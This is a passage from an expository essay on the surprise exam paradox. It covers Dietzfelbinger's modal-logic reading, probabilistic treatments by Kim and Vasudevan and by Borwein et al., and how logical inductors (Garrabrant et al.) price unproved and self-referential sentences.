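In his 2026 analysis, Dietzfelbinger represents the student's knowledge as a set of axioms about the teacher's choice. The teacher can choose any of the five days or no exam. An exam on a given day is a surprise if the axioms allow that day but don't prove that the exam is on that day or earlier.

He finds the same mistake in five steps of the elimination argument. The students first argue correctly that if the announcement is true, the teacher hasn't chosen "no exam". They then add to their axioms that she couldn't have chosen it. They do the same for Friday, Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday. But a true statement about her actual choice needn't follow from the axioms. Suppose the axioms allow only Monday to Thursday, and the exam is on Wednesday. The exam isn't on Thursday, but the axioms still allow Thursday, which is why the Wednesday exam is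 a surprise.

Let σ be the sentence "there will be a surprise exam". Dietzfelbinger uses modal logic to argue that the students rely on □σ, where the box now means that σ holds in every world they consider possible. This assumption is contradictory, by the elimination argument. He thinks the announcement gives them only ◇σ, meaning that σ holds in at least one such world.

He compares the teacher to a chess player who says "I will checkmate you in one move". The opponent can see from the board that such a move exists, and the announcement doesn't remove the other legal moves. Similarly, the students can work out for themselves that a surprise exam is possible. If the teacher is free to give no exam, an exam on any of the five days will surprise them. If the rules require an exam, one on any day except Friday will.

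Dietzfelbinger criticises Quine for using "know" without defining it, but reaches much the same conclusion. He says his result supports the naive view, of which Quine's is an example. Both deny that the students can use the truth of the announcement as a premise. Dietzfelbinger's version is more precise and doesn't require general doubts about the future.

The weak point in Dietzfelbinger's argument is the change from "I will surprise you" to "I can surprise you". He justifies it by pointing out that a rational teacher who wants to surprise the students will do so whenever she can. But if the students trust her to do this and the rules require an exam, they can rule out Friday, and the elimination argument begins again. He replies that the students can't treat her rationality as a proven fact, because this leads to a contradiction. That is right, but a student can be fairly confident that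 the teacher will avoid Friday without treating it as an axiom, and Dietzfelbinger's axioms can't represent that confidence.

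## Students who assign probabilities

A student who assigns probabilities can think a Friday exam unlikely without ruling it out. For this student, we replace "finds a proof that the exam is tomorrow" with "gives an exam tomorrow a high probability". The teacher may then be able to keep her promise most of the time, even if she can't be sure of keeping it.

### A teacher who draws the day at random

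Suppose an exam is certain, the teacher picks one of the five weekdays at random with equal probability, and the student knows this. On Sunday evening, he assigns a probability of 1/5 to an exam the next day. If no exam comes, this rises to 1/4 on Monday evening, 1/3 on Tuesday, 1/2 on Wednesday, and 1 on Thursday. If only certainty spoils the surprise, the teacher fails to surprise him only when she picks Friday, which has a probability of 1/5.

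Leaving Friday out of the draw raises the teacher's chance of failing to 1/4 if the student knows she has done so. If there has been no exam by Wednesday evening, the student is then certain that it is on Thursday. If the teacher also leaves out Thursday, the chance is 1/3, and if only Monday remains, she always fails.

The teacher could secretly leave Friday out of the draw. If there has been no exam by Wednesday evening, a student who thinks every day, including Friday, was equally likely to be drawn gives a Thursday exam a probability of only 1/2, so she always surprises him. But this works only because he is wrong about how she chooses the day.

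If the student knows the method, the teacher does better by keeping Friday as a possible exam day and giving it a small probability. For each evening the student reaches without an exam, the table shows the probability he assigns to an exam the next day.

| Chances from Monday to Friday | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Chance of an exam that he is certain of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
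| 1/5 each | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 1/4 each, no Friday | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% | – | 25% |
| 24.75% each, Friday 1% | 25% | 33% | 49% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/16 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 6.25% |

She can bring the last figure as close to zero as she likes by making Friday's chance smaller still. However, in the third row, the student is 96% sure on Wednesday evening that the exam will be on Thursday, and few people would call that exam a surprise. We therefore need to limit how strongly he may expect the exam.

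### How likely the last day has to be

Let t be the highest probability the student may give to "the exam is tomorrow" on any evening before the last. Let pᵢ be the chance of an exam on day i, and rᵢ the chance that there is none before day i, so r₁ = 1.

1. On the evening before day i, if there has been no exam, the student's probability for the next day is pᵢ/rᵢ.
2. Before the last evening this is at most t, so pᵢ ≤ t × rᵢ.
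3. The chance of getting past day i without an exam is rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ − pᵢ, which is therefore at least (1 − t) × rᵢ.
4. Applying this n − 1 times gives rₙ ≥ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹. Since there will certainly be an exam, rₙ is the chance of an exam on the last day.

The chance of an exam on the last day must therefore be at least (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹, and an exam on that day always breaks the promise. The teacher can reach this minimum by tossing, each evening, a biased coin that gives an exam with chance t, and holding the exam on the last day if the coin never gives one.

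With t = 1/2 and five days, the teacher's minimum chance of failing is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, as in the last row of the table. With t = 1/5 and thirty days, it is 0.8²⁹, or about 0.0015. An equal draw over thirty days does much worse. The student's probability exceeds 1/5 on the eve of each of the last four days, so the teacher has a 4/30 chance of failing, or about 13%.

By the same formula, she needs a term of 22 days to keep the student's probability at 1/5 or less while failing less than 1% of the time. To keep his probability at 1/100 or less with the same failure rate, she needs 460 days.

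The student can't eliminate days one after another because an improbable day doesn't stay improbable. In the last row of the table, he gives Friday a probability of 1/16 on Sunday, but 1/2 if there is still no exam by Wednesday evening. In the elimination argument, he establishes "not Friday" on Sunday and still uses it on Wednesday.

### What it means to accept the announcement

In this example the student is certain of the exam but not of the surprise. Kim and Vasudevan, in *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, ask more generally when he can be said to accept what the teacher told him. They allow for the possibility that there will be no exam, and use two thresholds, both above 1/2:

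- The exam is surprising if, just before it, the student gives "no exam today" a probability of at least α.
- He accepts the announcement if he gives a surprising exam a probability of at least β.

This makes surprise more than a lack of expectation, since nobody is surprised when a fair coin lands heads, even though nobody expected it to. Whether the announcement is true also depends on how the student responds to it. They compare the student to a reader who hears that the ending of a novel will surprise him. If he then suspects the butler, the claim is true only if the butler is innocent.

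They prove that the student can't be certain that there will be a surprise exam. If he were, he would stay certain whatever he learned, because conditioning on new evidence leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. If no exam had come by the evening before the last day, he would be certain of one the next day, and it couldn't surprise him. So on Sunday he would be certain that the exam wasn't on the last day, and the elimination argument would rule out the remaining days. A probability of 0.99 can fall as evidence comes in, so a student who starts there can't rule out the last day in this way.

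Kim and Vasudevan concede that we don't need probabilities to find the mistake of assuming that the student will go on accepting whatever he accepts now. Probabilities are useful for describing a student who does accept the announcement. Suppose the exam is equally likely to fall on any of N days, and the student accepts whatever he gives a probability of at least α = 2/3. The exam is then surprising on every day except the last two, because when any earlier day arrives, he gives a probability of at least 2/3 to the exam not coming that day. He therefore gives a surprising exam a probability of (N − 2)/N. With six or more days, this is at least 2/3, so he accepts the announcement.

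In general, the student can meet both thresholds if and only if

β ≤ 1 − αᴺ.

This result is closely related to the formula for the last day. If an exam is certain, the last day takes the place of "no exam", since neither can surprise the student. Setting α = 1 − t and N = n − 1 then gives the earlier result. The paper's proof covers every way of assigning the probabilities, so the teacher can't reduce her chance of failure by letting the student's probability exceed t on some earlier evening.

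The condition also explains why the announcement seems more reasonable when the term is longer. If α and β are equal, the highest value they can have is about 0.62 with two days, 0.75 with five and 0.92 with thirty. With one day, they can't both exceed 1/2. With two days, the student can accept the announcement only if he doubts that there will be an exam. Kim and Vasudevan show that his probability for an exam must then be below 3/4. For example, he might give the first day 45%, the second 10% and no exam 45%.

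When β is exactly 1 − αᴺ, only one assignment of probabilities works. It is the same as if the teacher tossed a biased coin each day, and an exam on any day, including the last, would surprise the student. So if he reads her announcement as strictly as possible, it doesn't rule out any day, though it may make some days more likely than others. With α = β = 3/4, he can accept the announcement in a term of five days or more, but he can give every day an equal chance only if the term has at least twelve days.

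The student has been compared to an author who believes each claim in her book but writes in the preface that it must contain errors. Each evening, the student believes there will be no exam the next day, but he expects one of these beliefs to be false.

### Other ways to measure surprise

The results depend heavily on what counts as a surprise. According to Kim and Vasudevan, Hall suggested in 1999 that a reasonable student might give Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday 31% each, Thursday 6.2%, Friday 0.7% and no exam 0.1%. Hall treated a probability of 99% as enough for knowledge. Even if there has been no exam by Thursday evening, this student gives Friday only 87.5%, so he never knows the evening before that the exam is coming. He does know on Sunday, with a probability of 99.9%, that there will be an exam and that he won't know its day in advance.

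He also assigns a probability of 99.2% to an exam before Friday, so by Hall's standard he knows that it won't be on Friday. Kim and Vasudevan think he shouldn't be able to learn this from a strict reading of the announcement. He still can't go on to eliminate Thursday, because if there has been no exam by Wednesday evening, the probability of a Friday exam has risen to 10% and he no longer knows that the exam won't be then. But he is then 89% sure of a Thursday exam. By Kim and Vasudevan's standard, only an exam on Monday or Tuesday could surprise him.

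In 2000, Borwein, Borwein and Maréchal measured surprise by the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the event, and asked which chances maximise the average surprise. For a five-day week in which an exam is certain, we can work backwards from Friday, choosing the best chance for each day in turn. This gives Monday to Thursday about 16%, 17%, 17% and 18%, and Friday 32%.

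So a teacher who wants the greatest average surprise should make Friday the most likely day, although a Friday exam isn't surprising at all. A high chance of Friday keeps the student from expecting the exam too strongly on the earlier evenings. But this teacher breaks the original promise almost a third of the time, so average surprise is a poor guide for keeping that promise.

### Probability still assumes omniscience

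So far the student has been uncertain only about what the teacher will do. His calculations have been perfect, as the rules of probability require. One of these rules is that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so the student must be as sure of the digit as he is that 1 + 1 = 2.

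Suppose the teacher chooses the day by that digit, with 0 or 1 for Monday, 2 or 3 for Tuesday, and so on. A student who obeys the rules of probability knows the day as soon as he hears the method. A real student who hasn't calculated the digit would give each day a probability of 1/5, as if the teacher had drawn the day at random.

The usual defence of the rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But anyone who knows the digit can take advantage of a student who doesn't. To avoid every such loss, the student would have to be logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that nobody who calculates efficiently can keep making money from the student for ever.

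### A market in unproved sentences

The student's probabilities serve as prices for shares in sentences. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the student will buy or sell a share at 30 cents, he gives the sentence a probability of 30%. He revises his prices every day as a separate program lists more theorems. That program can be the student program P with a search limit that grows by one symbol a day, so that on day n it lists every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n symbols.

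Suppose a share in 1 + 1 = 2 always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. The proof has 29 symbols, so it appears on day 29. Before then the trader spends at most $14, and every share bought afterwards brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader is exploiting the market, which means that its possible loss is limited but its profit isn't.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficient trader can exploit. An efficient trader is a program that computes its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

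A program can produce such prices. It goes through all the efficient traders, gives each a budget and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It then looks for prices at which this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain can never exceed one dollar. Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders are not allowed to jump when a price changes slightly. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

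The prices can be accurate long before the proofs are found. If an efficient program can write out a list of theorems, one for each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if the proofs are extremely long. If the price kept falling below, say, 90 cents, a trader could buy each time, wait for the proof, and keep making a profit this way forever.

The finite consistency statements are such a list. If PA is consistent, the probability assigned to Con(n) on day n tends to 1, and the same is true for Con(2ⁿ) or any other computable length. P has no comparable shortcut. But if PA's axioms are true, the probability assigned to Con(PA), which covers proofs of every length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

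This applies to the unique-proof version of the exam. For each large N, PA proves that the announcement to P rules out Friday, but P can't find a proof much shorter than N symbols. These statements form an efficient list, so their prices tend to 1. A logical inductor can therefore assign a probability near 1 to the claim that the announcement rules out Friday long before anyone could prove it.

The student's probabilities also distinguish what the announcement implies from what the student expects. For large N, PA refutes the exam-eve version, so the probability of that announcement tends to 0. PA also proves that the announcement implies an exam on Wednesday, so the probability of this implication tends to 1. PA has no axioms about the exam day, so the probability of "the exam is on Wednesday" settles strictly between 0 and 1.

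A market that paid out only on proofs couldn't do this. It would price both "the exam is on Wednesday" and its negation at zero, since PA proves neither. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) makes the general point that logical induction avoids pricing both at zero by valuing shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems listed so far. One of the two sentences is true in each assignment, so their prices must add up to about a dollar.

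### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth a dollar, but at 60 cents it is false and they are worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this resembles the unexpected hanging, since the sentence is true exactly when the student thinks it unlikely.

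They prove that the price tends to 50 cents when the limit is 50 cents, and likewise for any other limit strictly between zero and a dollar. The price gets so close to the limit that efficient traders can't tell which side it will fall on. A trader who could react to the smallest difference would always win, but the requirement that orders not jump excludes such traders.

Each of these sentences is still either true or false. The prices are computable, so a teacher with enough time can calculate the price on day n exactly and see whether it is below 50 cents. The student's price only reflects that he has no efficient way to tell.

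Kim and Vasudevan find the same borderline in the one-day exam. If α is 1/2, a student who gives the exam a probability of exactly 1/2 also gives a surprising exam a probability of 1/2. If either threshold is any higher, he can't accept the announcement.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't extend the comparison to an exam week, and a brief search found no fuller treatment of the exam in their framework. We can sketch one using Kim and Vasudevan's imagined teacher, who has a brain scanner and gives the exam only when it would surprise the student. Each evening she reads the probability he assigns to the sentence "the scanner permits an exam tomorrow", and the scanner permits one if and only if this probability is below t. She gives the exam on the first permitted day.

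Every exam she gives then keeps the promise of surprise, even if the assigned probability was only slightly below t. However, a week may pass without an exam. By the theorem, the assigned probabilities tend to t, and over a long series of evenings the fraction on which the scanner permits an exam keeps coming back close to t. If the evenings were also independent, which the theorem doesn't guarantee, a five-day week would have a chance of about (1 − t)⁵ of passing without an exam, or 1/32 for t = 1/2. Kim and Vasudevan's strictest reading of the announcement gives the same chances, with α = 1 − t.

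### Trusting one's later beliefs

The student in the elimination argument relies on what he will know later in the week. Löb's theorem prevents PA from offering a general trust of this kind. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove two weaker results about sentences from an efficient list:

- The price today approaches the price that the student expects, on average, at a later date.
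- Suppose he learns that his later price for a sentence will be above p. His price for the sentence today, given this information, is then at least about p.

Ordinary probability has the first property too, and it doesn't require the student to keep his beliefs. With the halving chances, he gives a Friday exam a probability of 1/16 on Sunday. By Wednesday evening, there is a 7/8 chance that the exam has already taken place and this probability has fallen to zero, and a 1/8 chance that it has risen to 1/2. The weighted average is still 1/16. He can trust his later self completely and still know that he may come to think a Friday exam much more likely than he does now.

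The second result needs the word "about" because some sentences refer to their own prices. Take a sentence that is true if and only if its price next month is below 50 cents. If the student learns that this price will be exactly 50 cents, he can conclude that the sentence is false, so his price today should be near zero. If he learns only that it will be extremely close to 50 cents, his price today is about 50 cents. He generally trusts his later self, but he can correct it when he knows exactly how it will misprice such a sentence.

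### Why this doesn't settle a particular week

All these results concern what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. If there were such a program, we could use it to decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a threshold that the price failed to stay above after the day the program gave. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that PA doesn't prove settles below a dollar.

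Although we can calculate a search limit above which P refutes the exam-eve announcement, we can't predict what probability a logical inductor will assign to an exam in any particular week. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its probabilities are changed on a finite number of days, so they could be absurd from Sunday to Friday and every theorem about logical inductors would still hold.
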